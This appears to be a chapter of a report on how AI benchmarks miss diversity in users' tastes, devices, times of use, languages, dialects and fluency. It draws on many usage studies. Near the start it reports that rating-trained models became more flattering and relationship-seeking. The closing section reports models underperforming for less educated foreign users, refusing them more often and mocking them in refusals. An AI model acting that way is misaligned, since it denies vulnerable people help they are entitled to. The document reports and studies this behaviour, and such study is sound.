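These tasks did not involve chatbot answers, and the largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the gaps may differ when current commercial models judge chatbot answers. For example, a model that mispredicts how offensive Black readers find a comment could still correctly predict which recipe they find clearer.

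Evaluators can reduce the influence of a judge's taste by giving the judge explicit criteria. In ExpectBench, where the criteria come from users' later messages, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores on 283 criteria correlated at 0.96 with those of four human annotators.

### How much taste is shared

If most people want the same things from an answer, an unrepresentative panel does little harm. Experiments with personalised models support this view. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and had them compare four models blind. One was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together, and another also learned each person's own preferences. Participants preferred both to an ordinary model, but the personal version did only marginally better than the shared one.

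Training on ratings also made the models wordier, more flattering and more likely to try to form a relationship with the user. Many people can therefore prefer answers that aren't good for them.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reached a similar result with the original PRISM data. When they tried to predict which answers people would choose, information about the individual improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of shared preferences improved it by 1.11 points.

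Both results may understate how much people differ. People did differ consistently, especially over length, but the median participant in the analysis by Chen and colleagues had only six conversations, too few to estimate personal tastes well. PRISM's researchers also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, and the answers varied little in the values they expressed, so someone who likes long answers or religious advice had few chances to show it.

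Personal taste appears to matter more on Arena, where answers vary much more in length. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) fitted a model of voters' choices to 115,396 English-language votes. Voters valued accuracy most, but they differed widely in how much they cared about it and in their taste for length and tables. The researchers then simulated a system that picks the best of ten models' answers for each request. The system won 54% of the time against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro when it considered only the prompt, and 65% when it also considered the user's tastes.

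The 65% is a prediction, not a result from real users, and it assumes the system knows those tastes exactly and has ten finished answers to choose from. A system that needed less compute, because it learned a user's tastes from 40 choices and always used one model for that person, won only 53% of the time. Still, for 53% of simulated users, the best model was not the one that best suited the average user.

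Shared preferences can reasonably justify using an unrepresentative panel to judge which answer is more accurate, or which model leads by a wide margin. That justification is weak when models are close, or when people disagree about length, values or what is offensive. Recruiting better raters would make the average more representative, but many people would still prefer something else. In PRISM's American sample, the most popular model was a person's first choice among up to four answers only 45% of the time.

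## What do tests miss about time of day and device?

The same person may want a thorough report at a desk in the morning and two clear sentences on a phone at night. Usage studies show that people ask about different things at different hours and on different devices. None of these studies measured whether assistants answer worse at some hours or on some devices.

### What people ask Copilot, hour by hour

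The largest sample comes from Microsoft's *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 37.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Copilot, from 7 January to 25 September 2025. The study sampled about 144,000 conversations at random each day, excluding enterprise traffic and anyone signed in with a commercial or educational account. Automatic classifiers gave each conversation a topic, such as travel, and an intent, such as searching or seeking advice. The app a person used showed whether they were on a phone or a desktop computer.

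On phones, health and fitness was the most common topic at every hour and in every month. On desktops, work and career overtook technology as the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Religion and philosophy climbed in the middle of the night and stayed high until dawn, while travel rose during the day. In August, programming outranked games on weekdays, and the order reversed at weekends.

The study gives only ranks, which makes it less useful to test builders. Health could rank first on phones with 8% or 40% of conversations. A topic can also rise in rank without gaining share. Suppose religion makes up 3% of conversations at all hours, and five work-related topics each fall from 4% to 2% at night. Religion then rises five places. Test builders can't calculate a coverage ratio from these results because it requires each topic's share.

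Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe Copilot as a colleague on desktops and a confidant on phones. They sampled conversations rather than following individual users, so they can't tell whether the same people use it in both ways or whether phones and desktops have different users. Either way, a test made of office tasks leaves out much of what people ask on phones.

### How large the shifts are

A second Microsoft study, *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), does give shares, but only for health. It sorted more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026 by what the person wanted. Questions about symptoms made up 10.9%, and questions about conditions and their care another 8.0%. About one in seven of these concerned someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent.

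*Health Check*, the company's summary of the study (Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah), reports that emotional wellbeing accounted for 5.2% of health conversations at night and 4.3% in the evening, against 3.4% earlier in the day. Differences between devices were larger. People asked about symptoms and conditions at twice the rate on phones as on desktops, and emotional wellbeing was 75% more common on phones. Research and academic work was three times as common on desktops. Most health conversations came from desktops during the day and from phones at night, so some of the change at night may come from the switch in device.

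Claude usage also varies by day of the week, with personal use rising from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Anthropic found that business correspondence, marketing copy and slide decks gave way to emotional support, medical questions and investment advice at weekends, and that the shift was biggest in high-income countries. If every day had the same number of conversations, personal use would average about 39% over the week. A builder who collected prompts only on weekdays would give personal use a coverage ratio of about 0.9, a small error compared with the gaps between products.

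Claude usage varies more sharply by time of day for narrow topics. Requests for news peaked at 7 a.m. local time and requests for sleep advice at around 5 a.m. At 6 p.m., people asked for recipes 2.3 times as often as on average. These peaks are relative to each topic's own average, so even a sharp one can involve very few conversations.

American ChatGPT users show a similar early-morning pattern. In Rutgers University's *A year of what people ask AI*, health peaked at about one in eight conversations around 5 and 6 a.m., compared with 10.2% overall. Work peaked mid-morning at about one in nine. Few people are awake at 5 a.m., so the health peak hardly affects the daily average. If those hours held 3% of the day's conversations, the extra health conversations would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to health's daily share.

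An average score can therefore ignore time of day with little harm, as far as the mix of topics goes. The reason to test night-time use is how the answers affect the people asking. A parent whose baby has a fever at 3 a.m. can't call the usual doctor, and an answer that ends by advising that call leaves them with nothing to do until morning.

### Do people ask because the office is closed?

Iscenko and colleagues report that nearly half of the medical, legal, financial and government conversations in Google's data took place outside office hours (9 a.m. to 5 p.m. local time, Monday to Friday). They suggest that AI in effect makes these services available at all hours.

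The figure is less striking than it sounds. Office hours are 40 of the week's 168 hours, or 24%. If half of the questions fall within them, people ask about three times as many questions per hour when offices are open as when they are closed. Much of that difference comes from sleep. If people slept eight hours a night and asked nothing then, 72 waking hours would remain outside office hours, and the hourly rate would still be 1.8 times as high during office hours.

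OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) similarly claims that seven in ten American health conversations on ChatGPT happen outside normal clinic hours, defined as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. local time. It does not specify whether Saturday mornings count as clinic hours, which affects the result.

| Questions | Hours counted as open | Share of the week | Share of questions | Hourly rate, open ÷ closed | Same, leaving out sleep |
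| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google: medical, legal, financial, government | 9 to 5, weekdays | 24% | About 50% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI: health, if weekends count as closed | 8 to 5, weekdays | 27% | 30% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI: health, if weekends count as open | 8 to 5, every day | 38% | 30% | 0.7 | 0.3 |

During waking hours, OpenAI's health questions are more frequent when clinics are closed, on either reading, whereas Google's four topics are more frequent when offices are open. The samples differ in country and product, but the difference in categories probably matters more. Google's medical category covers dealings with medical services, and a separate category covers looking after one's own health. A question asked at midnight about a rash may fall into the second category and so be missing from the medical figure.

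Neither result shows that people ask these questions because offices are closed, since people also have more free time in the evening. A better test would compare these topics with others that need no office, such as recipes or films. If half of all conversations take place outside office hours, it is unremarkable that half of the legal ones do too.

Timing still matters for scoring because about half of the people with a question about a benefit form or a court letter ask it when they can't ring anyone. A judge who sees only the prompt text can't know this, and may give full marks to an answer that is mainly advice to contact the office.

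### Separating the mix of questions from the quality of answers

Suppose an assistant scores lower on night-time conversations than on daytime ones. Either people ask harder kinds of question at night, or the assistant does worse on the same kinds of question. An evaluator can separate these two effects using the weighted average from the first chapter, where w_g is the share of topic g and s_g is the score on it:

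S_night − S_day = Σ (w_g,night − w_g,day) × s_g,day + Σ w_g,night × (s_g,night − s_g,day).

The first sum changes the mix of topics and keeps the daytime scores. The second keeps the night-time mix and changes the scores within each topic. The same formula works for phones and desktops. In this invented example, health questions become more common at night and the answers to them get worse:

| | Share by day | Share at night | Score by day | Score at night |
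| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | 30% | 40% | 70 | 64 |
| Everything else | 70% | 60% | 85 | 85 |
| Overall | | | 80.5 | 76.6 |

The overall score falls by 3.9 points. The change in mix accounts for 1.5 of them, because 10% of conversations move from a topic with a score of 85 to one with a score of 70. Worse answers account for the other 2.4, because scores fall by 6 points in 40% of conversations.

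Researchers can estimate the first part from existing data, using the share of each topic at each hour, which some usage studies publish, and an ordinary benchmark score for each topic. The effect is small for emotional wellbeing, whose share of Copilot health conversations rises by 1.8 percentage points at night. Even if an assistant scored 20 points lower on emotional wellbeing than on other health questions, the night-time score would fall by less than 0.4 points.

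The effect of device could be larger. Symptom and condition questions make up 18.9% of Copilot's health conversations. If phones and desktops had equal numbers of health conversations, and these questions were twice as common on phones, they would make up about 25% of health conversations on phones and 13% on desktops. With the same 20-point gap, this difference in the mix of questions alone would put the phone score 2.5 points below the desktop score.

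The second part requires scores for the same topic at different hours or on different devices, which usage studies don't contain. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that they saw what people asked about their health but not what happened afterwards, and they leave response quality for later work.

There is reason to expect that this second part isn't zero. Someone typing on a phone in bed may leave out details they would include at a desk, and missing details lowered success more than any other difficulty in RUT-Bench, the test of agents with vague and hostile users. The right answer may also depend on the time. If a user asks about mixing two medicines at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, it is sensible to suggest a pharmacist, but late on a Sunday the user may need to know which symptoms justify calling an emergency line.

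How much of a difference comes from topic mix and how much from answer quality also depends on the categories. If an evaluator treats health as a single topic, a shift from nutrition questions to chest pain questions looks like worse answers within the same topic. With finer categories, it shows up as a change in mix. Evaluators therefore need categories narrow enough to compare similar questions before they attribute night-time failures to the assistant.

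Outside researchers could start with WildChat, whose timestamps and locations give an approximate local hour and whose browser headers often distinguish phones from desktops. They could take health prompts from each hour and device, give them to current models and have doctors score the answers. The results would reflect WildChat's unusual users and automated traffic. The study would also measure only the effect of the prompts, because a doctor reading the answers on a large monitor would not notice if they were hard to use on a phone.

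None of the main suites reports results by hour or device. WildBench, Arena-Hard, HealthBench and the Artificial Analysis index instead break scores down by categories such as task, topic or difficulty. WildBench could have reported results by hour or device, since its prompts come from WildChat. HealthBench has little to report because most of its patient messages did not come from real people.

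### Phones, voice and photographs

In some regions, people usually use assistants on their phones. Chadha and Saini (2026), in *How Gemini is speaking the language of Southeast Asia*, report that almost three in four Gemini requests across Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam come from mobile devices. More than 40% of prompts there involve voice, photographs or video, and 10% use voice alone.

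Both writers are Google executives, and their post promotes the product without explaining how Google counted a prompt. The figures describe the Gemini app, so they may include few people who use an assistant mainly through a desktop browser or an employer's software. Even so, 40% is too large a share to treat as rare. If an assistant scored 10 points lower on these prompts than on typed ones, a text-only test would overstate its average for these users by 4 points.

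Photographs are also common in manual work. Iscenko and colleagues found that car mechanics' conversations involved images or video more than twice as often as the average work conversation. Mechanics used the assistant for help with testing components, rewiring systems and inspecting parts for wear. In a written benchmark question about a worn part, somebody has already seen the fault and described it. A mechanic may want help with seeing and describing the fault, and may have only a dark, blurred picture taken under a car.

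An assistant that is spoken to first has to work out what the person said, and background noise, an accent or a change of mind halfway through a sentence can cause mistakes. A benchmark that starts from a clean transcript doesn't test for these mistakes. Chadha and Saini present spoken questions and photographs as a main way people use the app, but they give no score for either. They cite only Gemini's first place in SEA-HELM, an evaluation of language models for Southeast Asian languages.

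Some benchmarks do test spoken input. VoiceBench, from 2024, combines recordings of real people with computer-generated speech and varies the speaker, the surroundings and the wording. Such a test can show whether an assistant performs worse on spoken requests, but to weight its score, evaluators need separate data on how often people speak to assistants and what they ask about when they do.

The label "mobile" can also mislead. AndroidWorld, also from 2024, tests whether an agent can operate the apps on an Android phone when given a written instruction, but the default user giving that instruction could just as well be at a desk. A high score is evidence that the agent can find the right button, but little evidence that it understands a hurried message typed with one thumb.

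The best form for an answer also depends on the device. Voters on compar:IA, the French government's comparison site, slightly favoured long answers and bold text. In a spoken answer, bold text is useless and length takes up more of the listener's time, since speech can't be skimmed. A wide table that fits on a monitor may need sideways scrolling on a phone. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that an assistant on a phone might prioritise brevity and empathy more. That is a reasonable guess, but their data show which topics people raise on phones, not which answers they prefer, and a person with a frightening symptom may want a long answer on any device.

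### Screen readers and text messages

Many blind people use a screen reader, a program that reads the text on a screen aloud or sends it to a braille display. It presents a table one cell at a time, so a comparison that a sighted reader takes in at a glance can become a long string of numbers. It can't convey a chart that has no written description. An LLM judge that gives credit for neat formatting could score an answer higher even though it is harder for these users to follow.

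Screen-reader users are also hard to count. None of the usage studies or public logs described so far identifies them, and browser headers don't reveal a screen reader. An auditor therefore doesn't know what share of use comes from them or how much an assistant's score would differ for them. Asking people directly would establish their share of use, and testing answers with blind users would measure the difference in score.

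Text messages have much tighter limits. Iscenko and colleagues note that people in lower-income countries may reach AI services through ordinary phone calls and text messages, which their data on Google's app and search engine don't include. They also cite research from Sierra Leone in which a page of web search results used up to 3,000 times as much data as a text answer from an AI system. A teacher with a slow or expensive connection may only be able to use plain text answers.

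A single text message holds 160 characters in the Latin alphabet and 70 in scripts such as Arabic or Hindi's Devanagari. The average WildBench prompt, at 979 characters, would take seven messages to send. A builder could adapt an existing benchmark to text messaging by capping both the question and the answer at a few hundred characters. The ranking of models might change, because a model that scores well by covering every possibility would have to leave some out.

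## Which languages and dialects do tests cover?

About two thirds of the conversations in Google's data are in a language other than English. Many tests take their prompts from public chat logs, where English makes up a much larger share, and some, such as WildBench and Arena-Hard, keep only the English prompts.

### Languages in use and in the logs

Iscenko and colleagues found 143 languages in conversations with the Gemini app and AI Mode. After English and Spanish, the most common were Arabic, at just under 7% of conversations, and Portuguese, at just under 6%. Zhao and colleagues counted the languages in WildChat and several other datasets.

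| Source | Unit counted | English | Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini app and AI Mode | Conversations | Just over a third | 12% |
| WildChat | Turns | 52.9% | 2.7% |
| OpenAssistant | Turns | 56.0% | 17.6% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Turns | 78.0% | 2.4% |
| ShareGPT | Turns | 92.4% | 0.3% |

WildChat is the most multilingual of the three chat logs, but Chinese and Russian account for more than half of its non-English turns. Languages other than English, Chinese, Russian, Spanish, French and German make up 14.7% of its turns. In Google's data, Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Korean alone make up about 21%. OpenAssistant has plenty of Spanish because many of its volunteers wrote in Spanish.

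The comparison is rough. WildChat's figures end in May 2024 and Google's come from April 2026, when many more people used assistants. In mainland China, the Gemini app is available only through Workspace accounts, which Google excluded, so its data are a poor measure of how often people use assistants in Chinese. Google also dropped prompts of fewer than ten tokens. Models often need more tokens per word for non-Latin scripts, so this rule may have removed more short questions in English than in Hindi.

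The difference between turns and conversations probably doesn't explain the gap. Conversations in the region that includes the Middle East and North Africa have about 1.35 times the average number of turns, so counting turns would raise Arabic's share of Google's data. None of these differences seems likely to explain why Spanish is also more than four times as common in Google's data as in WildChat.

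### Do people switch to English for work?

Iscenko and colleagues found that in countries where English is not the language people use most with AI, it accounted for 14% of work conversations and 13% of the rest. This weakens the case for testing office tasks only in English on the grounds that people use it for serious work anyway. They also measured how many conversations in each country were in any language other than the one used most with AI there. The average was 26% for work and just under 24% for everything else.

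People switched languages more for some activities than others, but the importance of the activity doesn't seem to be the reason. The share outside the primary language was highest for volunteering (21.9%) and religion (20.5%) and lowest for household services (11.2%), with education and professional services near the average.

Iscenko and colleagues reason that if answers were much worse in other languages, people would move their most important conversations into English. The similar language mix is evidence against such switching, but it doesn't show that answers are equally good. A Turkish accountant may not know that the answer would be better in English, or write English well enough to ask for it. Someone who found the Turkish answers poor might use English for everything, or give up on the assistant.

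Google's test also misses some switching because of how it defines a primary language. If most people in a country already use English with AI, English counts as the primary language, and the test leaves that country out when it compares English use at work and elsewhere. English was the dominant language of the ChatGPT histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected in India, Nigeria and Pakistan. If Google's users there are similar, the test excludes some of the countries where switching to English matters most.

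English conversations in countries with another primary language had 9 to 12% more turns and 18 to 20% more tokens than other conversations about the same kind of activity. People may need more attempts to explain themselves in a second language, or they may choose English for harder questions.

### Translated questions and local questions

Builders can make a test multilingual by translating English questions, collecting questions written locally, or sampling what people type to an assistant. Translation makes languages easiest to compare, because the questions are the same in each one. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) uses it to extend MMLU, an English multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, to 42 languages. But the content remains largely American, so the Yoruba version may include questions about American law.

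*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) is a test built from local exams, with questions in 44 languages from 52 countries. Its successor, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), has more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages, 32 of them African, from 86 countries. Its questions come from school and university exams, professional qualifications and licensing tests such as driving exams.

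SEA-HELM, the evaluation for Southeast Asia that Google's executives cited, also relies on local knowledge. Native speakers help plan and build each dataset, and the prompts are in the language under test, according to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a report on a family of models for the region. IndQA, OpenAI's test of knowledge about Indian culture, uses questions from local experts.

| Test | Languages | Source of the questions |
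| --- | --- | --- |
| Global MMLU | 42 | An English test, translated by people and machines |
| INCLUDE | 44 | Local exams in 52 countries |
| INCLUDE-2.0 | 91 | Local exams in 86 countries |
| SEA-HELM, 2025 version | 5 | Datasets built with native speakers |

The INCLUDE-2.0 results show what a translated test can miss. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 translate every question into English and sort the questions into four groups by how local they were. Questions in the first group, such as physics problems, have the same answer everywhere. The second group covers local facts that English reference works cover well, and the third covers local facts found mainly in sources from the region, such as the name of a traditional instrument. In the fourth group, the right answer depends on the country, as with a speed limit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would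 score 25%. The two columns on local facts use the questions in their original language.

| Model | All questions, original language | All questions, in English | Widely documented local facts | Facts mainly from local sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7 | 71.2 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 | 71.3 | 86.1 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5 | 70.2 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 67.3 | 64.7 | 80.0 | 57.0 |
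| Llama 3.1-8B | 34.7 | 47.0 | 38.4 | 29.5 |

The leading models scored higher in the original language than in English, while most of the open-weight models scored lower. Poor translation probably explains part of the leading models' higher scores in the original language. Gemini scored 5.6 points higher in the original language even on questions with the same answer everywhere, where local knowledge shouldn't help. The difference was 11.9 points on facts from local sources, so asking in the local language may also help a model recall local facts.

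All the models did worse on facts from local sources than on widely documented ones, by an average of 14.5 points for the four commercial models. A translated American test would not reveal this weakness. The size of the gap is less certain, because questions about obscure facts may be harder for anyone, and because GPT-5.5 labeled which facts were obscure, matching human annotators 76% of the time.

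On 13.6% of the questions about local facts, the models as a group did no better than guessing in either language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of these. Romanou and colleagues interpret these failures as missing knowledge, though a mistake in an exam's answer key would produce the same result.

A single multilingual score can also lead people to choose the wrong model for their language. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average, but another model came first in 36 of the 91 languages. The difference was statistically significant in only eight of those, and the full rankings were similar across most languages, so Gemini was usually a reasonable choice. The overall ranking is least useful to speakers of languages such as Oromo, Maithili and Ewe, where the rankings differed most from it.

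The average gives each of the 91 languages the same weight, about 1.1%, although Spanish accounts for 12% of Google's conversations. *SEA-HELM* (2025) also weights languages equally. One model with nine billion parameters scored between 59.6 in Tamil and 67.2 in Filipino, and its overall score of 63.2 is the plain average of five languages. Indonesian counts as much as Tamil, a minority language in the region. Equal weights let small languages affect the overall score, but that score doesn't reflect how well a model handles the typical conversation.

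Tests built from local exams also have their own default user, who may speak any of 91 languages but always chooses from four answers. A high score shows that a model can pick the right answer, but not that it can explain a tenancy agreement in clear Tamil or understand Tamil as people write it in text messages.

### Local languages in Latin letters

Many people in South Asia type their languages phonetically in the Latin alphabet. Tests usually use the native script, so a model can score well on Hindi without being tested on Hindi in the Latin alphabet.

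In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) sampled 3,153 WhatsApp messages sent to an Indian non-profit that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn babies. The messages were in English, five Indian languages and Nepali. More than 80% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters, compared with about 40% of the Marathi ones. A test written only in native scripts would therefore leave out most of this service's Hindi users.

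The researchers asked models to label each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too unclear to tell, and compared their labels with human labels. The table gives averages for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek V3.

| Human label and model's label | Native script | Latin letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency, labelled correctly | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency, labelled not an emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
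| Emergency, labelled unclear | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Not an emergency, labelled correctly | 83.4% | 67.4% |

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the difference in script could cause nearly two million extra errors at this organisation alone. But the models recognised emergencies almost as often in Latin letters and dismissed fewer of them. Most of the extra errors involved routine questions, which the models more often called unclear. If the assistant then asks for more detail, the user loses time but may still get the right advice. A more serious problem is that the models missed about a third of emergencies in each script.

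Because people who type in Latin letters may also ask different questions, the researchers had GPT-4o translate the same 453 HealthBench prompts into each language in both scripts. Performance was still 5.4 points lower in Latin letters, on a measure that combines how many cases a model finds with how often its labels are right. This gap depends partly on how well GPT-4o imitated people's spelling.

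Converting the real messages to native script removed most of the problem. After GPT-4o converted them, its own score rose from 75.9 to 80.1, slightly above its 78.5 on messages already in native script. Qwen's rose from 70.5 to 78.0. The models could evidently recover the meaning, but they used it less reliably when they had to read and classify a message in one step. A developer who tested only in native script would have no reason to add the conversion.

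### Several languages in one message

People also mix languages within a sentence. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?" ("What do I have to do to get this loan?"). A language count has to label such a message as Hindi or English, so it doesn't record the mixture.

Das and colleagues rewrote existing test questions in English mixed with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil, all in Latin letters, at three levels of mixing. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 68.7% in English to 61.2% at the heaviest level, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 61.4% to 54.1%. The models also often failed to follow an instruction to reply in the user's style. Claude reverted mainly to English in 36% of its answers and Gemini in 45%.

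These figures need caution because software produced the mixtures, and the results list identical scores for three different models, which suggests an error in the data. Claude's score also fell by 7.5 points in total, 5.3 of them at the lightest level of mixing. A little mixing may have caused most of the drop, or translating and respelling the questions may have made them harder.

Some methods work well on mixed-language text. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) trained simple detectors to spot unfaithful answers from the internal activity of three small models. Detectors trained on unmixed Hindi or English also worked on Hindi-English mixtures, with scores of 0.88 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mixed questions were again artificial, so real messages might be harder.

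Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used donated ChatGPT histories from four countries to study how people actually use several languages. They measured how often conversations were in each country's dominant language, and compared task requests with conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections.

| Country | Dominant language in the sample | Share in that language, task requests | Share in that language, expressive conversations |
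| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | English | 88.6% | 68.7% |
| Nigeria | English | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Pakistan | English | 86.7% | 73.9% |
| Brazil | Portuguese | 85.2% | 76.3% |

A test built only from task requests would make Indian users look far more English-speaking than they are. Most of the difference comes from the topics people discuss. Within the same topic, the median gap between expressive and other conversations was 0.8 points. Test builders could therefore capture much of the variety in language by covering the right topics in the languages people use for them. The gap was sometimes larger. In India, 70.8% of expressive conversations about emotional struggles and self-worth were in English, compared with 80.7% of other conversations on that topic.

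The study can't show how often people mix languages. Its detection software is designed for standard spelling and often misidentifies mixed text and Hindi or Urdu in Latin letters, so the researchers recorded only whether a conversation was in the dominant language. A half-Hindi message could be classified either way. The expressive label is also unreliable, since it matched human judgment only 35% of the time. The figures do show that many people who use English with an assistant also use other languages, so they could mix them.

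### Regional and social dialects

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) converted test questions into several English dialects and gave them to models including GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. On questions that a model had answered correctly in Standard American English, accuracy in Singaporean and African American English was 5 to 16 points lower on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, and 7 to 20 points lower on MMLU.

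Counting only the questions that a model first got right exaggerates the effect of dialect, because some of those answers were lucky guesses. Suppose a model can reliably answer half the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest. It gets 62.5% right, and a fifth of those correct answers are lucky guesses. If the same questions were then put in a dialect that caused it no difficulty, but it guessed afresh, it would get only 85% of the previously correct ones right, a drop of 15 points. Models often repeat their guesses, so the real distortion is probably smaller. Average accuracy also fell when the researchers counted all the questions, so the dialects seem to have caused some difficulty, at least for these small models.

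Most tests of African American English use artificial or stylised text, according to De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*. They instead took 100 six-turn excerpts from a collection of recorded conversations and had GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash identify five grammatical features of the dialect and write a suitable next turn. Using real speech helps, because simulated customers matched African American and Indian users less closely than they matched speakers of Standard American English. But people may write to a chatbot quite differently from how they talk to each other.

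Dialects are also missing from the usage figures. Google merges regional varieties, such as Brazilian and European Portuguese, into one language, and the public logs have no field for dialect. Even when people write in the same standard language, the right answer can depend on where they are. The speed limit on a country road, for example, is different in Bolivia and Spain, so a test that records only "Spanish" can't show whether the assistant answered for the right country.

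## What happens to people who write or read less fluently than the tests assume?

Even within one language and dialect, some people get more from an assistant than others. They may spell better, know which facts to mention, read long answers more easily, or have more practice at correcting a bad reply. These abilities don't always go together. For example, a doctor who types carelessly may still mention an important symptom that a better speller would leave out.

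| Ability | What a chat log shows | What it doesn't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling and grammar | Mistakes in each message | Whether the person was in a hurry or didn't know better |
| Knowing what information to give | Facts that the person adds later | Facts that the person never mentions |
| Reading | How difficult the answer is | Whether the person understood it |
| Skill with the tool | Follow-up questions and corrections | Why the person stopped |

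A dataset card can report users' education or first language only if the collectors asked, as PRISM's did but WildChat's did not. A card can also list filters, such as those that drop short or vague prompts, so readers know what kinds of messages are missing. Neither a card nor a log shows how well someone reads unless the collectors tested it.

### The reading level of answers

In its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic had a classifier estimate how many years of education a person would need to understand each prompt and each of Claude's answers. On average, the answers required about one more year of education than the prompts. The gap depended on what the user wanted Claude to produce.

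| Output | Reading level of answer minus prompt, in years |
| --- | --- |
| Images and graphics | +2.6 |
| Games | +1.9 |
| Apps and websites | +1.7 |
| Emails | +0.3 |
| Academic papers | 0.0 |
| Blogs | −0.1 |

One innocent explanation, which Anthropic suggests, is that prompts are often terse and informal, while Claude replies in polished prose. Someone who types "logo for bakery, blue, no text" may still read fluently. The small gaps for emails and blogs fit this explanation, since those prompts often include a draft in the same style as the finished text. The gaps are also largest where reading matters least, since a person who wants a picture can ignore the accompanying text.

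The worrying explanation is that some people write simply because they read with difficulty, and the answers are too hard for them. An average gap of one year doesn't rule this out. Even a gap of zero wouldn't, because prompts can contain other people's writing. If a patient pastes in a hospital letter and asks what it means, the prompt has the letter's reading level, and an equally difficult reply would show no gap but be little help. Researchers would have to check what people understood from the answers to find out which explanation is right.

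An answer in simple words can still be hard to use if it leaves an important question until last. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical advice for patients, discusses an answer in which the assistant needed one more fact from the user but asked for it only at the end. A person who feels dizzy may stop reading before reaching the question.

### Benchmark questions in other styles

Testers can estimate how much writing style matters by changing the style of a question and keeping its content, as Truong and colleagues did with the 1,200 invented writers from the first chapter. They created these writers by combining each of 100 short character descriptions with each of 12 traits, such as "elderly", "less than high school-educated" or a native language.

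Ten open-weight models answered the rewritten questions, which came from tests of reading comprehension (CoQA), common sense (CosmosQA) and data-science programming (DS-1000). Truong and colleagues compared the quarter of personas with the best results to the quarter with the worst, and report average differences of 20 percentage points on CoQA, 11 on CosmosQA and 28 on DS-1000.

These figures are probably relative changes, not percentage points. Truong and colleagues illustrate them with Qwen-3-32b, whose accuracy fell from 78% to 73% on CosmosQA and from 18% to 12% on DS-1000. The second drop is only 6 points but a third of the model's original score, and a model that starts at 18% can't lose 28 points.

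Education had a clear effect. Fourteen personas ranked in the worst quarter on all three tests for at least six of the ten models, and nine of them were described as "less than high school-educated". If that trait made no difference, about one would have had it. The lowest-ranked personas' questions had simpler sentences and more expressions of uncertainty. Spelling can't explain the result, since the model that rewrote the questions was told to make no grammatical errors. However, real people who left school early may write differently from these personas.

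The rankings of the ten models barely changed. In a simulation based on the public DS-1000 leaderboard, one model could move up 14 places or down 19 depending on the mix of personas. That range is probably too wide, because the simulation changed one model's score and held the others fixed, whereas in the experiment the same personas tended to lower every model's score on that test.

Real prompts show a similar pattern. To study the features of non-native English, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, created 190,911 variants of 174,000 prompts that people had written for help with writing tasks. They collected answers from 34 open-weight models. The models didn't copy misspellings into their answers, but they mirrored the prompt's vocabulary and rhetorical quality. The least fluent prompts got substantially worse answers overall than the most fluent ones.

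An assistant that mirrors a user's writing style can help or harm them, depending on who will read the text. Someone who asks in plain English how a pension works may find a plain answer helpful. If the same person asks for a job application letter, they may get a weaker one than a fluent applicant would, and the employer will compare the two.

### Telling the model who is asking

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave models the same multiple-choice questions preceded by different short biographies of the user. The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country. The questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, all now old.

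One set of biographies differed only in education and country. Claude answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for an educated Iranian user and 69.3% for a less educated one. For American users, its score fell much less, from 94.1% to 91.7%. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in this comparison, though it lost two to three points with less educated users in another. Llama's science score fell sharply with every biography in the set, including those of educated Americans, so education alone can't explain its results.

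Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of refusals to less educated users and under 1% of refusals to highly educated users.

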